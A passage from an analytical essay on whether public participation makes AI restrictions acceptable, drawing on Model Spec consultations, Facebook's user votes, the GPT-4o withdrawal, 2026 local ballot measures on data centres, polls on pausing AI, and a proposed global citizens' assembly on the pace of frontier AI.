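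OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules with a high level of authority. The hard rules, which users cannot switch off, have the most authority, so the public has the least influence over them. There are good reasons not to let a survey of 1,000 people change a rule against helping with weapons. But these are also the rules for which the company most needs another source of acceptance.

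### The Model Spec revision of October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a Model Spec reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the announcement and attributes none of the changes to public consultation. It reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and it mentions feedback only as something the company will learn from in future.

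The revision changed hard rules less than other parts of the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the most basic prohibitions were the same as in the previous version and that the order of authority among instructions was fundamentally the same. But OpenAI had removed sections on loving humanity and being curious as part of cutting its guidance on style. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

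Public input could still have had some influence. In March 2026 OpenAI said that many changes since the first version had come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Some of those changes may have survived the revision. But staff from several departments approve each update, and OpenAI has not published a record that would let outsiders trace the five values, or the removal of a section, to public input.

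### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has held larger discussions about AI, called Community Forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should behave. They read background material, talked in small groups online, questioned experts and answered a survey before and after. Most thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to seem human if users knew that it was AI. At a second forum on AI in 2024, nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

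These forums gave people more time to learn and argue than a survey in which they rank answers alone. But Meta does not appear to have published a list of the resulting product changes, so it is hard to know what participants achieved. Surveys of the participants show how their opinions changed during the discussion, but not whether they would accept a rule they still opposed.

### Experts, juries and algorithms

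*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, the social media experiment in which participants favoured experts over juries of users, asked 93 American Facebook users about decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The researchers collected real posts that might incite violence, express hatred or spread misinformation, and used nine that divided opinion. Each participant saw four of these posts with randomly assigned verdicts, one attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. After each verdict, participants answered five questions about legitimacy, which gave a total score between five and 25.

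Based on earlier work, including Fan and Zhang's study of digital juries, the researchers expected juries to seem more legitimate than experts because juries represent the community. But expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. No other difference between processes was statistically significant. At the end, participants compared the four processes directly. Some named more than one, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

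| Process | Most trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 9% | 46% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but this did not make its decisions seem more legitimate overall. Many people preferred groups to individuals, and a quarter said a single contractor would apply their own beliefs. That may be one reason contractors did so badly in the direct comparison.

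Agreement with the verdict mattered more than any of this. Each additional point of agreement raised perceived legitimacy by 1.87 points. If agreement was measured on a five-point scale, as seems likely, people who fully agreed with a verdict rated the process about 7.5 points (4 × 1.87) higher than people who fully disagreed. That is about four times the largest difference between any two processes.

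Agreement with the decision also had roughly the same effect whoever had made it, so there was no sign that a better process made an unwelcome decision easier to accept. However, an experiment with 93 people could easily have missed a modest difference.

The participants were bystanders, and people whose own posts Facebook had removed might have cared more about having a fair hearing. The experiment also tested how rules are applied, not how they are written. Someone might want experts to decide whether a post breaks a rule against incitement, but want the public to help write the rule. The result is therefore stronger evidence against letting a jury of users judge individual refusals than against a project like Collective Constitutional AI.

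### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Facebook once gave its users something closer to a referendum. In February 2009, after protests over new terms of service that seemed to give it permanent rights to whatever people posted, it withdrew the terms and promised users a say in future changes. If more than 7,000 people commented on a proposal, users could vote on it, but the result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users took part. The figures below are approximate.

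| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new terms of service | 666,000 | 0.3% | 74% in favour | Adopted the terms |
| June 2012, changes to terms and privacy policy | 343,000 | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted the changes |
| December 2012, changes that included ending the votes | 669,000 | 0.07% | 88% against | Ended the votes |

Voters got what they wanted only when they agreed with Facebook. By December 2012 the company had about a billion users, so around 300 million had to vote to make the result binding, roughly 450 times as many as did. Users formally had the power to stop a change, which would put them near the top of Arnstein's ladder, but the threshold made the votes advisory in practice, and Facebook went against the result. This fits the definition of tokenistic participation fairly well, although the company had announced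 the threshold in advance and gave reasons for abolishing the system. It said that the 7,000-comment trigger encouraged people to post many comments instead of good ones.

The low turnout does not show whether the users who didn't vote accepted the rules. They may have been content, unaware of the vote, or sure that voting was pointless. Facebook kept growing after the votes ended, so any resentment did not drive most people away. But leaving meant losing touch with friends, and people may stay with a service whose rules they think are illegitimate. Chatbot users can usually switch more easily, so their continued use is slightly better evidence of acceptance, though still weak.

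A company that wanted users to decide a rule about refusals could set a much lower threshold, or ask a random sample and promise to follow its decision. A sample would solve the turnout problem, but it could easily leave out the people who care most.

### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning or consultation. One of them was GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner. A minority of users objected strongly, some saying they had lost a tool they relied on for work and others a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

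At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

Withdrawing a model is different from forbidding it to answer a question, but it can feel similar to users because the chatbot no longer responds as it used to. The withdrawal may also have had a safety benefit. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and critics worried that the model's agreeable manner could encourage unhealthy dependence. The protesters were therefore losing something that might have been bad for some of them, as is often the case when people object to safety rules.

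The first protest achieved more in a few days than most of the formal consultations had in months. Users could reasonably conclude that complaining after a decision works better than taking part before it. But the episode doesn't show that a consultation would have prevented the anger. Someone who thinks of a model as a friend may not accept its removal no matter how the decision was made.

OpenAI published its collective alignment results less than three weeks after the first protest. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, one of which came from GPT-4o. They could say whether they liked that answer, but OpenAI did not ask them whether people should be able to keep the model.

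Even if OpenAI had asked a representative sample of users about the withdrawal, the answers might not have helped much. Suppose the withdrawal would badly affect 0.1% of users. A random sample of 1,000 would include one of them on average, and would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including none. Restrictions on a model's behaviour often affect few users too, because most people never make the request that a rule forbids. To find out whether participation makes a refusal more acceptable, a company would have to study the people it refuses. It could tell a random half of them how the public had helped write the rule, then compare how many in each half accept the refusal, rephrase the request or leave for another chatbot.

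## Limits on computing power and data centres

On 3 November 2026, about 80% of those who voted in Trenton, Ohio, chose to ban large data centres in their city. Residents therefore know who made the rule, whereas chatbot users rarely find out who wrote the rule behind a refusal. That day, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against data centres in 40 of them. Participation can evidently produce restrictions, but it does not necessarily make the losing side accept them. The developer with the most to lose from the Trenton ban sued the city nine days after the vote.

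### Three things called compute limits

A cap on training runs would forbid training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. No country appears to have adopted such a cap.

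Some laws instead let companies train models of any size but impose duties above a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents, and the largest of these developers must also publish their safety plans.

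Local limits apply to data centre buildings. A town may ban them altogether, ban only those that use more than a certain amount of power, or stop issuing permits for a few months.

The public had little say in the thresholds. In 2020 the European Commission consulted the public about regulating AI, but negotiators added the threshold only in late 2023, in closed talks. The people who later helped draft the EU's code of practice could not change the threshold. In California, experts appointed by the governor invited comments on a draft report before legislators debated the bill. Only the local limits regularly went to a vote.

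Those local limits have the weakest connection to AI safety, as a rough calculation shows. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Suppose a developer fills a 25-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment, and performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

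Number of chips: 25,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 18,000

Combined speed: 18,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

Time to reach 10²⁵ operations: 10²⁵ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.4 million seconds ≈ 16 days

The same data centre would exceed the Californian threshold in just over five months and the proposed treaty's cap in less than two days. Newer chips would reach both limits sooner. A town could therefore ban every data centre its residents consider large and still allow a training run that the treaty would forbid.

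### What voters decided in November 2026

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them, according to Giella's *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026). The table groups the 27 using the counts in Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026), with the measures left over in the last row.

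| Kind of measure | Number approved |
|---|---|
| Complete ban | 5 |
| Partial ban | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Statement of opposition | 2 |
| Zoning rules, or a vote on each large project | 5 |

Some of the 41 votes were only advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists advisory questions in Illinois and New Jersey, and a binding rule in one Wisconsin community that requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so in many places residents demanded the vote themselves.

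Meta plans a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people. Voters there removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted by 325 to 105 against a new review process for large developments. It would have required an independent technical review, more public information, at least one public hearing and written findings. Voters therefore turned down a right to more participation. The mayor had argued that the process would cost too much for a city of Harwood's size and could affect other businesses. The process would not have applied to the multibillion-dollar data centre already planned there, so the vote was not a clear endorsement of data centres.

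A month later, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, gave data centres a clearer victory. Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that residents allowed the local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction. The city council had approved the financing in July, and opponents had collected 425 signatures against each of its two parts to force a referendum. But McCauley points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the vote was on how to finance the project, not whether to build it. Two more votes were due in December, on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and a 25-megawatt limit in Mandan, North Dakota.

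Voters' stated reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Trapnell adds water, noise and pressure on the electricity grid. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that when he knocked on doors, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

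AI safety may still have influenced some votes. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centres as at least a major influence on their choice for Congress, but the question combined the two, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about dangerous models. The same poll found that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Someone who votes against a data centre to keep her electricity bill down isn't endorsing a cap on training, and might oppose one if she uses AI at work.

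### What the losers did next

Nobody appears to have asked the residents who lost these votes whether they accept the results. They would be the best people to ask, because they had the same chance to take part as the winners. Researchers could not easily compare towns that narrowly approved a ban with towns that narrowly rejected one, because most results were landslides.

Developers' reactions are better documented. Prologis, a property company, was planning a 250-megawatt data centre in Trenton, ten times the new limit. The city had changed its zoning rules in 2025 to allow data centres and issued the company a zoning certificate that December. A nearby resident appealed against the plans in April 2026, and the city kept issuing permits until the appeal failed in June. Prologis says it had spent more than $42 million before the vote. In its federal lawsuit, it argues that the ban is unconstitutional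 and cannot apply to a project that already has permits. Lawyers for local taxpayers disagree, according to Nissley's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (2026), and residents have demanded that the city revoke the certificate.

A company with this much at stake would probably have sued over a council's ban too, so the lawsuit does not show that the referendum failed to improve acceptance. But it illustrates how a process can seem fair to voters and unfair to a company. Prologis could not vote, and in its view the city changed the rules after the company had followed them. An earlier or better-attended public meeting before the referendum would not have removed that complaint. Only a different rule, such as an exemption for projects with permits, would have removed it, and that exemption would have allowed the data centre many residents wanted to stop.

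Other developers have made similar arguments, claiming that officials exceeded their authority and denied companies due process or equal protection (Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*). In Frederick County, Maryland, developers used the courts to prevent a vote on an ordinance creating a data-centre zone. A judge agreed with them that the county's charter does not let voters overturn this kind of law (Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

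The developers of a data centre in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, were more accommodating. They had applied before the city adopted stricter zoning rules in October 2026, so planners judged the project by the old rules and approved it unanimously, despite residents' opposition. One of the developers, Boyle Construction, said they were still trying to meet as many of the new requirements as possible. This looks a little like voluntary compliance, though it is easier to accept rules that aren't binding. The city had adopted the rules without a referendum.

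Companies sometimes withdraw without waiting for a vote. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped its plans for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. Moving the project is enough for a town worried about noise, but it does very little to slow the growth of AI, because Microsoft did not agree to have less computing power.

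Landowners have received less attention than developers. A farmer who hoped to sell land for a data centre may lose more than anyone else in town, but a legal claim based on that hope is harder to defend than one based on a permit and $42 million of spending. These landowners would be worth interviewing because their losses are large and many of them can vote, which Prologis cannot.

State legislatures could override local bans, but many state politicians are siding with voters. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argued before the election that state intervention had helped get housing built but was unlikely to rescue something as unpopular as data centres. New York already has a statewide moratorium, and a bill with stricter rules is on its way to the governor, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). But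 in Illinois, talks on state rules stalled after the election, according to Dougherty's *Data center inaction* (2026).

The change began before November. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 11% of data-centre bills for the 2026 legislative sessions offered new or larger incentives to developers, down from 32% in his previous review. In September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost to a candidate who promised a moratorium. Politicians who had seen Abbott's defeat, or the recall in Piqua, had a reason to go along with the votes whether or not they thought them fair.

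The industry had tried to influence the elections. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a network of groups, backed by donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that spent millions of dollars on races around the country with little success. The companies had a say, but there is no sign that this made them more willing to accept losing.

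### Secret approvals and late hearings

Many residents who supported the November restrictions had lost earlier decisions, when officials approved projects with little public involvement. In *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, LeRoy (2026) describes how companies hide their plans with non-disclosure agreements, code names and intermediaries who buy the land. LeRoy, who has campaigned against corporate subsidies for decades, wants states to require full disclosure 90 days before any final vote on a large project, with at least three public hearings in that time.

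Residents of Tucson, Arizona, reacted badly to secrecy about a large data centre known as Project Blue. Local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and many residents learned of the project only in the summer of 2025, when it was well advanced. After angry public meetings, the city council voted unanimously not to annex the site. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city boundary.

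In Trenton, an activist accused officials of lacking transparency and failing to address concerns about noise, water and air pollution from a data centre. She thought residents should have been able to vet and approve the project. Her complaint is partly about process, but residents with the same worries might have opposed the data centre even after many hearings.

The other contests suggest that a bad process does not always lead to a ban. In Harwood, the council rezoned land for a data centre in September 2025, and a supporter of the proposed review process said residents had been "blindsided" by the speed. Three-quarters of voters still rejected the review. In Clarksville, the council approved the bonds first and residents had to force a vote, but the voters then backed the council. Neither ballot offered a chance to stop a data centre, so voters may have been responding more to the question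 than to how officials had behaved.

LeRoy thinks disclosure would help communities oppose, improve or support each project, but he does not promise that it would make data centres more popular. A developer who agreed to 90 days of scrutiny might face better-organised opponents, but would learn about them before spending $42 million.

### What research on energy projects found

Wind farms and power lines have caused similar disputes for much longer. Radtke's *Barriers and benefits of public participation in energy transitions* reviews 129 studies published between 2012 and 2023, mostly about Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Participation tended to build trust and acceptance when it began early, was transparent and gave people meaningful influence. But it did not guarantee acceptance, and badly designed processes could increase resistance. Radtke also cites research suggesting that participation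 without real influence can do more damage than no participation, even turning some early supporters of a project against it.

Radtke points out that the lack of a fair process can provoke opposition, but that providing one does not necessarily create acceptance. This fits the data-centre disputes well, because people may regard a hearing as the least they are owed and still find the project unacceptable. An open process in Trenton might therefore have removed one grievance without saving the data centre.

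The review does not show how large these effects are, because Radtke sorted the studies' findings into categories without combining their numbers, and the studies defined participation in different ways. Consultation and informing the public were the most common kinds (54 and 50 mentions), so the evidence is weaker on what happens when residents make the decision themselves.

In *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2023) took a more statistical approach. They coded 305 published cases of environmental decision-making in 22 Western democracies, recording who took part, how intensively they communicated and how much power they had. Decisions tended to protect the environment better when participants had real power over them. This does not show that the people who lost out accepted the decisions, though Newig's group does regard acceptance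 as one way participation could help authorities carry them out. But a stronger rule gives its opponents more to object to, so participation could improve a rule while making it harder to accept.

Both studies apply only indirectly to limits on data centres. Most disputes over wind farms are about whether residents will accept something the authorities want to build, whereas after the November votes it was companies that had to accept a result residents had won. Radtke's review therefore helps to explain why so many data centres ended up on the ballot, but is much less useful for predicting how a developer will react to losing a vote.

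### From a town to a training run

Voters would face a different trade-off with a national cap on training than with a local ban on data centres. People living near a data centre can hear it and may blame it for their electricity bills, and if they ban it, they can still use AI systems that run elsewhere. A training cap would protect them from a danger they cannot see, and might deprive them of better systems wherever they lived. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for safety in several countries, which gives some reason to expect support for a cap, but the landslide votes over data centres add little to that evidence.

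Developers would also have much more reason to fight a cap on computing power than the loss of a single site, because a cap is harder to avoid. Microsoft could leave Caledonia and build somewhere else, but under a national cap a developer would have to stop or go abroad, and an effective international cap would rule out going abroad. A government that feared falling behind might take the developers' side. Voters in one country also have no say over whether another country complies with an international cap.

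Each voter has less influence in a larger vote. Only 430 people voted in Harwood, so most of them probably knew someone on the other side. The United States has no national referendums, and no international body could hold one on a treaty. In survey experiments, referendums modestly increased acceptance. A citizens' assembly could advise on a cap, but it might not have even that effect on people who only read about it.

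Local restrictions could together act much like a national limit. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If enough of these states restricted them, developers could run short of good sites. That would favour companies that had already built data centres, regardless of whose models were safer. It could also push construction into towns with less power to refuse. No electorate would have chosen this distribution of burdens, and the losers could fairly say that nobody had heard their objections.

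A training cap would also need frequent changes, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. In June 2026, residents of Monterey Park, California, became the first Americans to ban data centres by public vote. They can be confident that the ban will last, because only another ballot measure can overturn it (GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers* (2026)). A training cap with the same protection would be obsolete within a few years. The AI Act avoids this problem by letting the European Commission adjust its threshold. A referendum on a cap would probably have to delegate the number too, so developers' losses would depend mostly on a figure that voters had not chosen.

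## Pauses and bans on developing or using AI

A pause requires decisions about what stops, who checks and what would end it, though not agreement on a number of computing operations. A slowdown in frontier development binds the few companies that build the most advanced models, and perhaps the governments that compete through them, whereas a ban on use binds many people in one setting, such as the pupils of a school district. Public participation has a better chance of reconciling people to a ban on use, because those who lose out are individuals who deal directly with whoever made the rule. The public already mostly favours a slowdown, and the losers who matter most are organisations.

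### What Americans told pollsters

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 that each asked about the pace of AI in different words.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
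| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
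| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

In polls taken about a week apart, 55% of CBS respondents and 77% of Quinnipiac respondents wanted to stop or slow down AI. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing down included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave people a reason to choose them, while the other two options gave no reason. A Wall Street Journal poll also included a reason, and 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026).

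None of the five questions Hendrix compares mentioned a drawback. Three did not propose a policy, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to act. In AP-NORC's own report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) adds that large shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and that promoting innovation also had similar support in both. Poll respondents could support both goals, but a pause could force them to choose.

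Support in a poll is weaker than acceptance in two ways. First, the polls did not ask opponents whether they would put up with a pause. In the CBS poll, 44% wanted to keep the current pace or speed up. They would be the decision losers under a pause, and nobody knows how many of them would accept it. Second, supporters might change their minds once the pause began to harm them. If one in ten of CBS's 55% did so, support would fall to 49.5%. Most of that 55% wanted only a slowdown, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

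Support can also grow after a restriction takes effect. Stockholm's congestion charge was unpopular before its trial in 2006, but a narrow majority of the city's voters backed it that autumn, and support later rose further. Drivers could see that traffic had fallen, but if an AI pause prevented a disaster, people would see the delay to the next model and not the benefit.

The losers would also be concentrated in one party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats wanted to stop or slow down AI, compared with 41% of Republicans. An assembly might help, because 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. In the Irish experiment by Germann and colleagues, the people an assembly made more accepting were those who distrusted politicians.

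### Who asked for a slowdown

In 2026, calls for a slowdown came from inside the AI industry as well as from its critics. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the open letter Pacing the Frontier by late July. SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), a transcript of a talk by Tang, quotes the letter as asking Washington to back work with other countries on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Someone could sign the letter because they wanted those means to exist and still oppose a pause now.

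In September, the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators lasting access to their systems. That month, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight at the Pro-Human Assembly, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). By early December, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had written to workers at frontier AI companies asking them to consider leaving (Scott, 2026, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*).

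President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Supporters of a pause would therefore have to persuade the federal government, among others, and the government had the power to prevent one.

### An assembly to set the pace

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, think citizens could help to break this deadlock. They had already called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In September 2026 they proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI, independent of both AI companies and national governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). Their argument has three premises:

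1. Rival companies and rival governments would all prefer a shared slowdown to a race, and they race only because they do not trust each other to slow down.
2. They would slow down if they had assurance, which requires a way to verify what others are doing and a witness that every side believes.
3. An independent assembly can help to supply that assurance.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only because he fears that somebody else will.

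Invented payoffs make the logic clearer. The table shows what an AI company gains, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better if

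4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* > 2/3.

Assurance is valuable in this game because it can raise *p* above two-thirds. But if racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* whatever *p* is. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, so no witness could change its decision.

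The first premise therefore depends on how much a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 and a lead is worth 5, but the lead carries a probability *q* of a catastrophe worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *q*), which is less than the shared slowdown only if *q* is above 20%. If the catastrophe is worth −10, the threshold falls to about 7%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tang. People who share that estimate could easily see the race as a stag hunt, even if others see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark suggests that he values the lead more than the shared slowdown.

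The companies' behaviour gives the premise some support. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run required a sacrifice, which an endorsement does not. But one company's delay does not show that its rivals would also have stopped if they had trusted it, let alone that the Chinese government would have.

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument against binding rules for the companies is "If we slow down, China wins," so ending the international race would remove their best excuse. This seems right, but it means that an assembly that reassured only the companies would achieve little.

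The second premise is the most plausible. The promised evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, and Landemore and Tang see this as the beginning of verification. But they also recognize that evaluators will not reassure a rival company or a foreign government if the company hires them and writes the risk thresholds they judge it by.

It is much less clear whether an assembly would do better. Its members could choose the thresholds and question the evaluators in public, and since none of them would own an AI company, they would have less reason to be lenient. But a thousand ordinary people can't find out whether a country is secretly training a model, which is what its rivals want to know. They would have to rely on the inspectors, so a government that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to believe the assembly. The assembly's independence would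 also be difficult to secure, because organisers could hardly choose members by lottery in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

The evidence on fair procedures does not settle whether the proposal would work, because the proposal relies on a different mechanism. Residents accept a data-centre ban more readily if they think the town treated them with respect, whereas a company in a stag hunt, where slowing down benefits it only if its rivals do the same, slows down if it expects them to, regardless of whether the process was fair. Meta was consulted on the EU's code of practice and still refused to sign it, so that case gives no reason to think consultation would be enough.

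Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that shared rules can work where voluntary promises fail. Manufacturers switched to other refrigerants once there was a date for phasing out the old ones. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and substitutes were becoming available. Governments negotiated it without a citizens' assembly, so it is better evidence for shared rules than for letting citizens set them.

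Fair procedures could still matter indirectly. If an assembly had recommended a slowdown, a president who wanted one might find it easier to defend, and voters who disliked it might be slightly more willing to tolerate it. But the assembly's recommendation would not show what the other country was doing.

### Speed, secrecy, expertise and enforcement

In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts the most obvious objection to a global assembly, that it would take too long, and proposes a process with three tiers. First, AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people about what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the issues with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, national and local assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly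 that could ratify or replace the earlier results. If there were no time to finish the later tiers, the first draft would still be available.

The fastest tier depends on the companies, since only their chatbots reach enough people, and this dependence is hard to reconcile with the independence that the September proposal requires. Landemore acknowledges the problem and cites a comparison by The Economist, in which the values expressed by 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She writes that a draft made this way would have limited legitimacy, but so did early constitutions written without women, and later generations corrected them. That precedent is somewhat reassuring if the draft is a statement of principles, but much less so if a company or country has to stop work because of it.

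In a speech transcribed by SayIt (2026), Tang describes a faster example of participation, in which a Taiwanese mini-public spent an afternoon discussing fraudulent advertisements on social media. Its ideas included making platforms pay for victims' losses and slowing traffic to platforms that ignored lawful notices. In the vote, 85% thought the result was a great idea, and the other 15% said they could live with it. Parliament passed a law within a few months. According to Tang, deepfake advertisements later fell by more than 94%.

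The 15% are a rare case of people being asked about something close to acceptance of a restrictive technology rule, separately from whether they agreed with it. But they had taken part, and the rule targeted fraud, which hardly anyone supports. The platforms bore the burden, and they had a fine or a bill to avoid. A pause in AI development would divide people more, and a mistaken decision would do more harm.

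Secrecy and expertise are also obstacles, because detailed evidence about a dangerous model could itself be dangerous. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies should not diagnose technical incidents or choose emergency responses, and that they are better at deciding beforehand how much risk a society should bear and what officials may do in a crisis, then reviewing afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. Landemore and Tang's separation of the evaluators from the witness is compatible with this. But the review would be convincing only if members could see enough evidence to catch a lie, and a government might refuse to show confidential test results to people from a rival country.

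An assembly also cannot force anyone to obey. Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. Those who defied the constitution would suffer some damage to their reputation and could be excluded from joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. She concedes that many countries violate the declaration every day. Exclusion from chips would be a more serious threat, but governments would have to carry it out. They include the American government, which can already restrict exports of the most advanced chips but is also competing in the AI race. Weak enforcement may be enough if the race really is a stag hunt, but almost certainly not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

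The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. This criticism applies strongly to a pause, because someone has to defend and monitor it for years after a randomly selected assembly has disbanded.

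The proposal's supporters do not want everything to slow down. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that known safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that the computing power for poorly understood systems should go to safer areas. This might make a slowdown easier to accept, since users would keep much of what they value. But it would also give companies more opportunities to argue that their next model counts as safe.

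### Bans in schools and rules at universities

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week.

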